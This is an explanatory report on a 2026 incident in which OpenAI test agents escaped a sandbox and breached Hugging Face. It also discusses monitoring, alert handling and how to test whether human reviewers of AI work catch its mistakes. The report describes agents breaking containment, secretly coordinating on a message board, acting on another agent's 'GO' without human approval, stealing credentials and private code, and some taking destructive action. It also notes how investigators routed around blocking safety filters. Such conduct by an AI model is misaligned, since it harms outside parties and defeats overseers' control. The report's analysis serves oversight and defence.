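An agent that reaches the internet from a place where it is supposed to have no access has broken a security boundary, but the team had some reason not to be alarmed. AI models in training often find shortcuts that their developers did not intend, such as looking up an answer online, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of those it has seen, so this could look like another bug to fix. On 26 May, agents also used leaked account tokens, which work like passwords, to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether the team knew about this, and has no evidence that it was connected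 with the July break-in.

Training continued by default while an alert waited, which could make the problem worse because training rewards whatever leads to success. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the attack. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained during the weeks when the first board existed.

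### 27 June: the test continues

A security tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using the software server to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The evening before, agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the on-call staff knew this, and responders found the evidence only on 5 July. It also does not cover how long the on-call staff spent on the case, or whether they thought the behaviour was normal for a hacking test, believed the sandbox would hold, or did not want to lose the results.

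Knowing about the later break-in makes the decision look worse than it may have been. A fairer test is whether pausing was worthwhile given how often such alerts are false alarms. Suppose pausing a run costs $20,000 in wasted computing and staff time, and prevents $2 million of harm if the agents are escaping. By the rule in the previous section, staff should pause if the chance of an escape is above about 1%. They should therefore have paused if one in 50 such alerts came from a real escape, but not if only one in 500 did. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its tests set off.

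However, the on-call staff had more evidence than the alert itself. Network scans are expected in a hacking test, but agents passing messages through a shared server are not, because the agents were supposed to be working separately. That finding should have raised the staff's estimate of the chance of an escape well above the rate for scanning alerts in general. The test could also have been run again after a pause, so pausing looks like the better decision given what the staff had already found, regardless of what happened two weeks later.

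Stopping that one run would have removed some agents from the server, where agents kept administrator control for another eight days. It might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents found another way out after OpenAI stopped the activity in July.

### 5 July: a quick repair and a quick restart

The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July. At 19:50 UTC that day, during the recovery, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the server offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident.

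The team recognised a real compromise, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was good work by ordinary standards, and it might have been enough against a person who had broken in from outside, but the agents came from a test that OpenAI was about to run again. Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached an outside website through the new server. The message board was back by that afternoon.

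OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use in May. During those eight days, this information, the most important in the case, did not reach the people who decided to restart. They may have thought they were only repairing a weak server, when they were also dealing with a group of agents that had learned to work together.

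### The days without an alert

OpenAI records no alert that reached its staff from 8 to 13 July, while agents prepared and carried out the break-in. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. These monitors covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding work, but not these tests.

The agents' texts contained plain warnings. One described an attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Another agent paused before running code there because the task did not seem to allow it. When a second agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had paused treated this as authorisation and went ahead. No person had received an approval request. Some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but this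 did not alert anyone either.

### How Hugging Face caught the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company detected an intrusion with a triage system that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. Linking several signals exposed the attack, which supports grouping related alerts. This is only one success, though, and the company does not report how many false alarms the system raises.

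It also does not report when the system first flagged the attack or when a person first looked. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recovered action came 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, according to the company's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). In that time the agents ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or datasets.

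Afterwards, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that an alert may have waited over the weekend, but does not prove it. The company also fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police.

There was too much evidence to read by hand in time. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups. At one minute per group, a single analyst would need about 105 hours. Hugging Face used AI agents instead and estimates that they did in hours what would normally take days.

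### An automatic block that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face's investigators first sent the attack records to leading commercial AI models. The providers' automatic safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In the terms used for alerts, this was a benign trigger, because the filters detected the attack content correctly but the sender was legitimate. The block interrupted urgent work during the incident.

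The investigators could not overrule the filters, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost. The harm was probably limited because an AI company has the equipment and skill to run a large model itself, whereas a hospital in the same position might have had no alternative.

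Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety filters, and advises organisations to choose and test a model of their own before an incident. Providers could also reduce the harm by approving known investigators in advance, as security companies do with containment actions. Without such approval, wrongly blocking a request does the most harm when the person making it is already responding to an attack.

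### 19 July: five and a half hours

The alert that ended the episode came at 12:03 UTC on a Sunday, just after five in the morning at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The company's security tool had detected unusual activity by accounts connected with the software server. At first, responders had no reason to link the activity to ExploitGym or to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier.

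They began stopping the tests at 17:37. By then the delay had been expensive:

| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | | The security tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents have stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents control the machine underneath the server |
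| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 00:55 | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the account |

OpenAI does not say how the delay was divided among waiting for a person, investigating, and stopping the runs. The split matters because faster paging would shorten only the wait for a person.

Stopping everything took much longer. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work using the same family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. Responders had no single control that could halt every run of a given type.

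OpenAI had already asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI dates this inquiry to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July.

On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's software server in its own investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name by 17 July, a more detailed conversation might have stopped the agents two days before the alert.

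### Thirty minutes to prove an alert false

In August, OpenAI announced two time limits. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

Under the second limit, a test with a serious alert stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, whereas on 27 June a test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. If this rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had paged staff immediately, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33. Even if the page had taken the full 30 minutes, the deadline would have been 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the theft of the secrets appears in the timeline.

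It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert was accurate, and the responders knew which test had caused it. They could have called it a false positive because the test was authorised, or a true positive because the agents were breaking the test's rules. OpenAI is therefore also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate. It includes attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders found on 27 June.

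Another weakness of the rule is that "false positive" is the only answer that lets work continue. A responder has 30 minutes to reach it, and the luggage experiment suggests that hurried people search less before deciding that nothing is wrong. Staff will probably accept the pauses if serious alerts are rare, but if ten arrive each week and most are false, they will be under pressure to clear them quickly. The published rule also leaves a gap when nobody answers the page, and in August OpenAI was still building a system to end tests in that case.

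### Is the new monitoring faster?

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its new monitors running. The replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system, which has four automated layers before the human response. The first layer is designed to miss little, even if that means many false alarms, and the later layers examine the flagged behaviour more thoroughly.

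Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The test may also have been easy. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour by studying this incident. If the replay used the improved monitors, it tested them on something they had effectively seen before.

Agents had reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server. Thirty hours before that leak was late on 9 July, so the replay probably counts from a later escape.

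Most importantly, the replay measures how soon a person would have received an alert, but not what they would have done about it. On 27 June, for example, a person received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue.

A case from September is better evidence, because people had to respond as it happened. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models and resumed it after 11 days. The Tribune does not report how long it took to stop the run, so the 18 minutes before review began are not directly comparable with the five and a half hours in July.

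OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central service that must approve requests before a model in a research task can produce output. Once somebody decides to stop a task, it stops within 35 seconds. The monitor can also stop a task without waiting for a person. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again. OpenAI first applied this rule to research on its most advanced models.

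This default protects against an attacker who disables the service, but it also means a technical fault could halt legitimate research across the company. OpenAI may think the risk is worth taking because a day's lost research is easier to recover than stolen data. A hospital might make the opposite choice for a system its wards depend on.

OpenAI has also come to rely less on catching alerts. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it now considers it the responsible approach to train its most advanced models without live internet access. Misjudging an alert does less harm if the agents still can't reach the internet.

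### Four different failures

An alert can fail to stop an attack because nobody sees it, somebody misjudges it, somebody judges it correctly but does not pass it on, or the person who understands it has no authority to act. The OpenAI case involved at least the first two of these failures, probably the third, and perhaps the fourth.

| Failure | Where it may have happened | What might help |
|---|---|---|
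| Nobody sees it | 8 to 13 July, when OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests | Wider monitoring, and paging at weekends |
| Somebody misjudges it | 27 June, and the decision to restart on 7 July | A list of findings that staff may not dismiss as part of a test |
| It is not passed on | Late May, and between 27 June and 5 July | A shared case history, and a rule about who must be told |
| Nobody present can stop the activity | No confirmed case | Authority for on-call staff to pause a run |

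The failure in the first row happened before any alert could be raised, because the monitors did not cover the tests involved. Calling more people at night would not have helped. If an alert at Hugging Face did wait over the weekend, paging someone sooner would be the right remedy.

The late May case is hard to classify. It belongs in the third row if the team understood the danger and told nobody, but in the second if the team thought the internet access was an ordinary bug. The message board is a clearer example for the third row, because responders had identified it on 27 June but the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about it.

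In the fourth row's case, the on-call staff's advice on 27 June suggests that they didn't stop the run because they thought it was unnecessary, not because somebody prevented them. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so their authority may have been unclear.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes the closest example of missing authority. Months before the attack, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

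The employees remained anonymous, although the newspaper saw their messages. A spokesperson said OpenAI takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns. The emails were a general warning rather than an alert about an attack, and nothing published shows that they influenced the on-call staff. But the employees could not impose the extra monitoring themselves, and the attack began in tests that the monitors did not cover.

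Fixing one of these failures helps less when the others remain. Suppose that each of the four steps (seeing the alert, judging it, passing it on and having the authority to act) works 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four then work in 41% of cases. Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 51%, because people would still misjudge some alerts, fail to pass on others or lack the authority to act.

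## How can an organisation tell whether its human check works?

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes is to plant some and count how many they catch. The figures that a security operations centre already has are a poor substitute. Average response time improves when analysts close alerts unread, and a high rate of agreement with the AI may mean either that the AI is good or that reviewers have stopped looking. Planting mistakes still leaves some doubt, since a team that catches all 60 planted mistakes could be missing about one in 20 of the AI's mistakes overall.

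### Same agreement rate, different catch rates

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 AI verdicts in a month and overrule 20, so both agree with the AI 98% of the time.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI verdicts | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts that reviewers catch | 18 | 10 |
| Right verdicts that reviewers overrule | 2 | 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 98% | 98% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
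| Wrong verdicts after review | 4 | 100 |

Team B's reviewers correct ten errors and introduce ten, so their work leaves as many wrong verdicts as before. In general,

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - ec - (1 - e)f$$

where $e$ is the share of AI verdicts that are wrong, $c$ is the share of those that reviewers catch, and $f$ is the share of right verdicts that they overrule. A manager who knows only the agreement rate has one equation with three unknowns and cannot work out $c$.

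Tracking agreement over time doesn't solve this, because agreement rises both when the AI improves and when reviewers get careless. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an AI system trained on reviewers' approvals may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Agreement would then rise because the review had got worse. They present this as a possibility and do not report a case from a SOC.

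Average containment times have a similar flaw. Suppose a team contains eight obvious attacks in 20 minutes each and two subtle ones in 200 minutes each, for an average of 56 minutes. If it misses the subtle attacks, they drop out of the calculation and the average falls to 20 minutes.

### Planting cases with known answers

A seeded test is a case with a known answer, placed in the normal queue. Airports do something similar when software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

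A planted case should carry a wrong AI verdict if analysts normally see the AI's verdicts. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed 17% of the relevant emails without AI and 46% with a wrong "not malicious" verdict, so a test without the verdict could make the check look much better than it is. The organisation should also plant harmless cases that the AI calls malicious, because otherwise an analyst who escalates everything would get a perfect score.

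Past alerts can supply realistic cases. Moosmann and colleagues used alerts that had gone through the SOC's ordinary software some weeks earlier, so the analysts were unlikely to remember them but the network had not changed much. They removed sensitive details, checked the answers against incident records and the list of the company's machines, and let analysts use their normal tools. Analysts had 30 minutes for six cases and did not know how many were attacks. On the two real attacks, the analysts gave a wrong answer or none in 5 of 24 judgements.

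Writing the answer key for a test is hard. Moosmann and colleagues list one of their six cases, a burst of Windows connection checks, as a false positive, but a footnote says the machine should never have sent that traffic and calls it "a true alarm". If the footnote is right, the analysts' overall accuracy falls from 83% to 75%. Security software had also blocked both real attacks already, and one analyst's explanation for a verdict was "action was prevented, it is OK". The test's designers need to decide in advance whether a blocked attack counts as an attack.

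The answer key should cover reasons as well as verdicts, because these analysts often reached the right verdict without a correct explanation. Some may have recognised a pattern they couldn't explain, and the three graders of the explanations initially agreed on only 82% of the grades. But an analyst who is right for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong, and she would still pass a test that records only verdicts.

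To find out whether an attack would raise an alert at all, an organisation needs a red-team exercise, in which people it has hired carry out a realistic attack on its systems. Planted cases can't show this. *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Secure.com recommends these exercises because an attack that the AI misclassifies produces no ticket for anyone to read. Secure.com also claims that AI detection tools lose 45–50% of their tested accuracy in live use. The article gives no method for that figure, so an organisation would do better to measure the accuracy of its own tools than to rely on Secure.com's estimate.

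### How many planted cases are enough?

If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of catching all of $n$ planted cases is $(1 - m)^n$. With 60 cases, this chance falls to 5% when

$$(1 - m)^{60} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m \approx 4.9\%$$

A perfect score on 60 cases rules out miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of cases, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer.

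The next table assumes 45 minutes for each case, the median investigation time in Kohgadai's survey.

| Planted cases | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% | 15 |
| 60 | 0 | 5% | 45 |
| 60 | 3 | 12% | 45 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 225 |

These limits apply only to attacks that resemble the planted ones. If all 60 cases involve stolen passwords, a perfect score is no evidence that the check would catch malware. The AI's real mistakes may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

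A good team score does not guarantee that each analyst is good. If 12 analysts share the 60 cases, each sees five, and an analyst who catches all five could still have a miss rate of up to 45%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Retraining analysts after every miss would be unfair, because nearly everyone would eventually be retrained. Even an analyst who misses only 5% of attacks has a 95% chance of missing at least one in a set of 60. A break is a small disruption and could follow a single miss, but retraining should wait for a pattern of misses.

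Managers may also want to know whether accuracy falls during a shift. Spreading 60 planted cases over eight hours gives seven or eight per hour, so one miss changes that hour's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Comparing the two halves of the shift is more realistic, but a team would still need about 200 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. It should plant the same mix of cases in both halves, since real alerts vary with the time of day. A small team cannot collect 400 cases in a reasonable time, so it would do better to schedule breaks without first proving that its own accuracy falls.

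### Reviewing closed alerts again

In a blind re-review, a second analyst judges a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the AI's or the first analyst's verdict. A third person settles disagreements. This tests the human check on real cases, including mistakes nobody would have thought to plant as a test.

Re-reviewing a random sample of closed alerts can easily miss attacks because they are so rare. Suppose a SOC closes 100,000 alerts in a month, re-reviews 300 and finds no attacks. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the closed alerts, or 1,000, could still be attacks. At 45 minutes each, the 300 reviews would take about 225 hours. A random sample is better at revealing common faults, such as a suppression rule that is too broad or a habit of closing alerts without checking the sign-in records.

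The SOC can find more missed attacks by sampling extra alerts from riskier groups, such as benign verdicts that followed empty log searches. It should still include some random alerts, and should weight the results by the size of each group when it estimates the total number of missed attacks.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. Reported emails can be used to estimate how many malicious ones both reviewers missed, because malicious emails are fairly common among them. Suppose two people independently review the same 400 reported emails. Each finds 40 malicious emails, and 32 of these are the same. The second person found 32 of the first person's 40, or 80%, so her 40 are probably about 80% of the total, which makes the total about 50. Together they found 48, so they both missed about two. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because an email that fools one person often fools another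 for the same reason.

How long a team keeps reviewing the AI's completed investigations depends partly on cost. Aaron Bugal of Sophos told PCQuest that these reviews are especially important in the first 90 to 180 days. Reviews in that period should reveal mistakes in the set-up, but the AI model, the network and the attackers' methods will all change later, so the team should then continue with a smaller sample.

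### Warning signs in the records

Decision times are easy to collect, but an average can hide rushed decisions. An analyst who spends about 10 minutes on every alert has the same average as one who closes 60% of them in 10 seconds and spends 25 minutes on each of the rest. The manager needs to see the spread of times for each type of alert, because ten seconds may be plenty for a false alarm that the analyst has seen a hundred times but far too little for an unfamiliar sign-in.

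Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for three patterns: reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, reviews don't get longer when cases get more complex, and reviewers stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. These patterns are reasons to look more closely, but they don't prove that a reviewer is careless. In Moosmann's study, only one analyst finished early, after 18 of the 30 minutes. That analyst was confident and among the three weakest performers. One case is weak evidence, though, and another of the weakest three was persistently unsure and struggled with the software.

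The share of approval requests that end in the default action shows how often no human made a decision. Suppose a company sends 200 requests in a month, 180 by day and 20 at night. If five of the daytime requests and 15 of the night ones go unanswered, the overall share is only 10%, but the night-time share is 75%. The company then responds to most night-time attacks with the default action. Even if the share is near zero, the check may not be working, because people could be approving requests from a locked phone screen without opening them.

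### Can the on-call person answer and act?

A drill sends a realistic request to whoever is on call, preferably without warning and sometimes at night. In the accounts clerk's case, the organiser could use a test account and a spare laptop instead of hers. The organiser should record when the phone rings, when the manager answers, when she has the evidence in front of her, when she decides and when the account is disabled. The manager should then undo the action, since someone must also be able to restore an account that was disabled by mistake.

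Timing each step separately shows where the delay is. If the manager answers the phone in two minutes but takes 20 to find her laptop and sign in, calling more people will help less than giving her a secure way to read the evidence on her phone. Changing the phone rota won't help if she can approve the request but nobody has permission to carry it out.

Four successful drills in a year are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. Drills are still worthwhile, because many of the faults they reveal persist until someone fixes them. One drill is enough to show that a phone number is wrong or an account lacks a permission. Whether a tired person wakes up is partly luck, so only repeated drills or the records of real requests can measure how often it happens.

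### The costs of testing

Planted test cases take time away from real alerts, which can delay the response to a real attack. They can also lead an analyst to disable a real person's account. Someone who knows about the test must therefore be available to intercept the analyst's response, and to withdraw the test if a serious incident begins. Staff should treat every case as real until that person tells them otherwise. The organisation should also keep test verdicts out of the records it uses to tune its filters.

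Testing analysts with planted attacks may change the detection rate it is meant to measure. An analyst who meets a planted attack every day sees far more attacks than she otherwise would, and people are better at finding targets that appear more often. The improvement is real, but it may end when the testing stops.

Staff may also see the tests as a trap. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Analysts who fear for their bonus may learn to recognise planted cases or escalate anything doubtful. An organisation can reduce these problems by telling staff in advance that tests happen, reporting results for the team and keeping individual scores out of pay decisions, for which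 they are too uncertain anyway. Announcing the programme doesn't necessarily spoil the results. The software testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, and most still approved the dangerous command.

### Losing the skill to check

As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice for the moments when they have to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an "irony of automation" in 1983. In a SOC, AI triage removes much of the Tier 1 work that teaches new analysts what normal activity looks like, so they may end up supervising kinds of investigation they have never done themselves.

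Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Much of the evidence they cite comes from other kinds of work or from people's own accounts. One early study, for example, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of the evidence measures how quickly a security analyst loses skill. The risk is plausible, and it could stay hidden for years because the AI would handle most cases correctly.

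One recommendation is that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. One unaided investigation a week would take 45 minutes, or about 2% of a 40-hour week. If some of these cases have known answers, the organisation can also measure whether unaided accuracy is falling. Analysts can use the exercise to practise the methods of the strongest analysts in Moosmann's study, who compared several fields in the logs, checked what the machine was for and searched for related events. Experience and confidence did not reliably predict good explanations, so senior staff may need practice too.

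### Does the law require a check that works?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention testing the overseers.

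A provider could therefore give a team a manual, a warning about automation bias, an override option and a stop button, yet the team might never catch a mistake. A regulator might still argue that such oversight isn't effective. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce, and finds that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness is also a weak protection, since many analysts in Microsoft's trial followed the AI's mistakes even though Microsoft had told them how often it was wrong.

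These requirements do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for public authorities.

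Most security tools will probably never come under Article 14. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes". As an example of AI that isn't high-risk, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a tool that watches an electricity grid's network for intruders, alerts security staff and is separate from the systems that control the grid. The example draws on draft guidelines and doesn't settle whether a tool that also helps decide when to shut down part of the grid is high-risk.

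AI can also be classed as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that a system outside the infrastructure category may still qualify this way. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reported in May that the draft guidance names cybersecurity AI as potentially in scope, but the July amendment has since narrowed the definition of a safety component. An ordinary triage tool that monitors office laptops is unlikely to qualify under either definition.

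Software that monitors the analysts may be more likely to count as high-risk than the AI they supervise, because Annex III of the EU AI Act covers workforce management. An organisation that uses AI to score its analysts' attention should check whether that tool is high-risk.

One duty in the AI Act does apply to ordinary security tools. Providers and organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. This is weaker than the original duty, which was to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. Meeting it doesn't show that a human check works, because a team could attend a good course and still catch no errors.

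The main American guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) incident-response guide, revised in April 2025. It recommends that organisations validate and prioritise incident reports, escalate them when necessary and learn from tests and exercises. The guide is generally voluntary for private companies and sets no pass mark for human reviewers. A company could nominally follow it by holding a yearly discussion exercise that never tests whether analysts spot an attack.

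The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, binds many organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health through national laws. An organisation must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due within a month of that notification. These deadlines depend on when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, so a team can meet all of them even if it overlooks an intruder for 122 days, the median for espionage cases in Google's *M-Trends*.

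| Rule | Does it cover AI triage in a SOC? | Could a check that catches nothing meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight | Usually not | The listed features, yes; effective oversight, arguably not |
| AI Act, staff understanding of AI | Yes | Yes |
| NIST guide | Yes, but generally voluntary for companies | On paper, if exercises never test reviewers |
| NIS2 reporting deadlines | Yes, for organisations it covers | Yes |
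| NIS2 duty to assess security measures | Yes, for organisations it covers | Only if the assessment leaves out the reviewers |

The last row comes from another part of the directive, which requires organisations to have policies and procedures for assessing whether their security measures are effective but does not prescribe a method. A company that counts human review among those measures could use seeded tests and drills as evidence, but an inspector would learn very little from a report on average response times.
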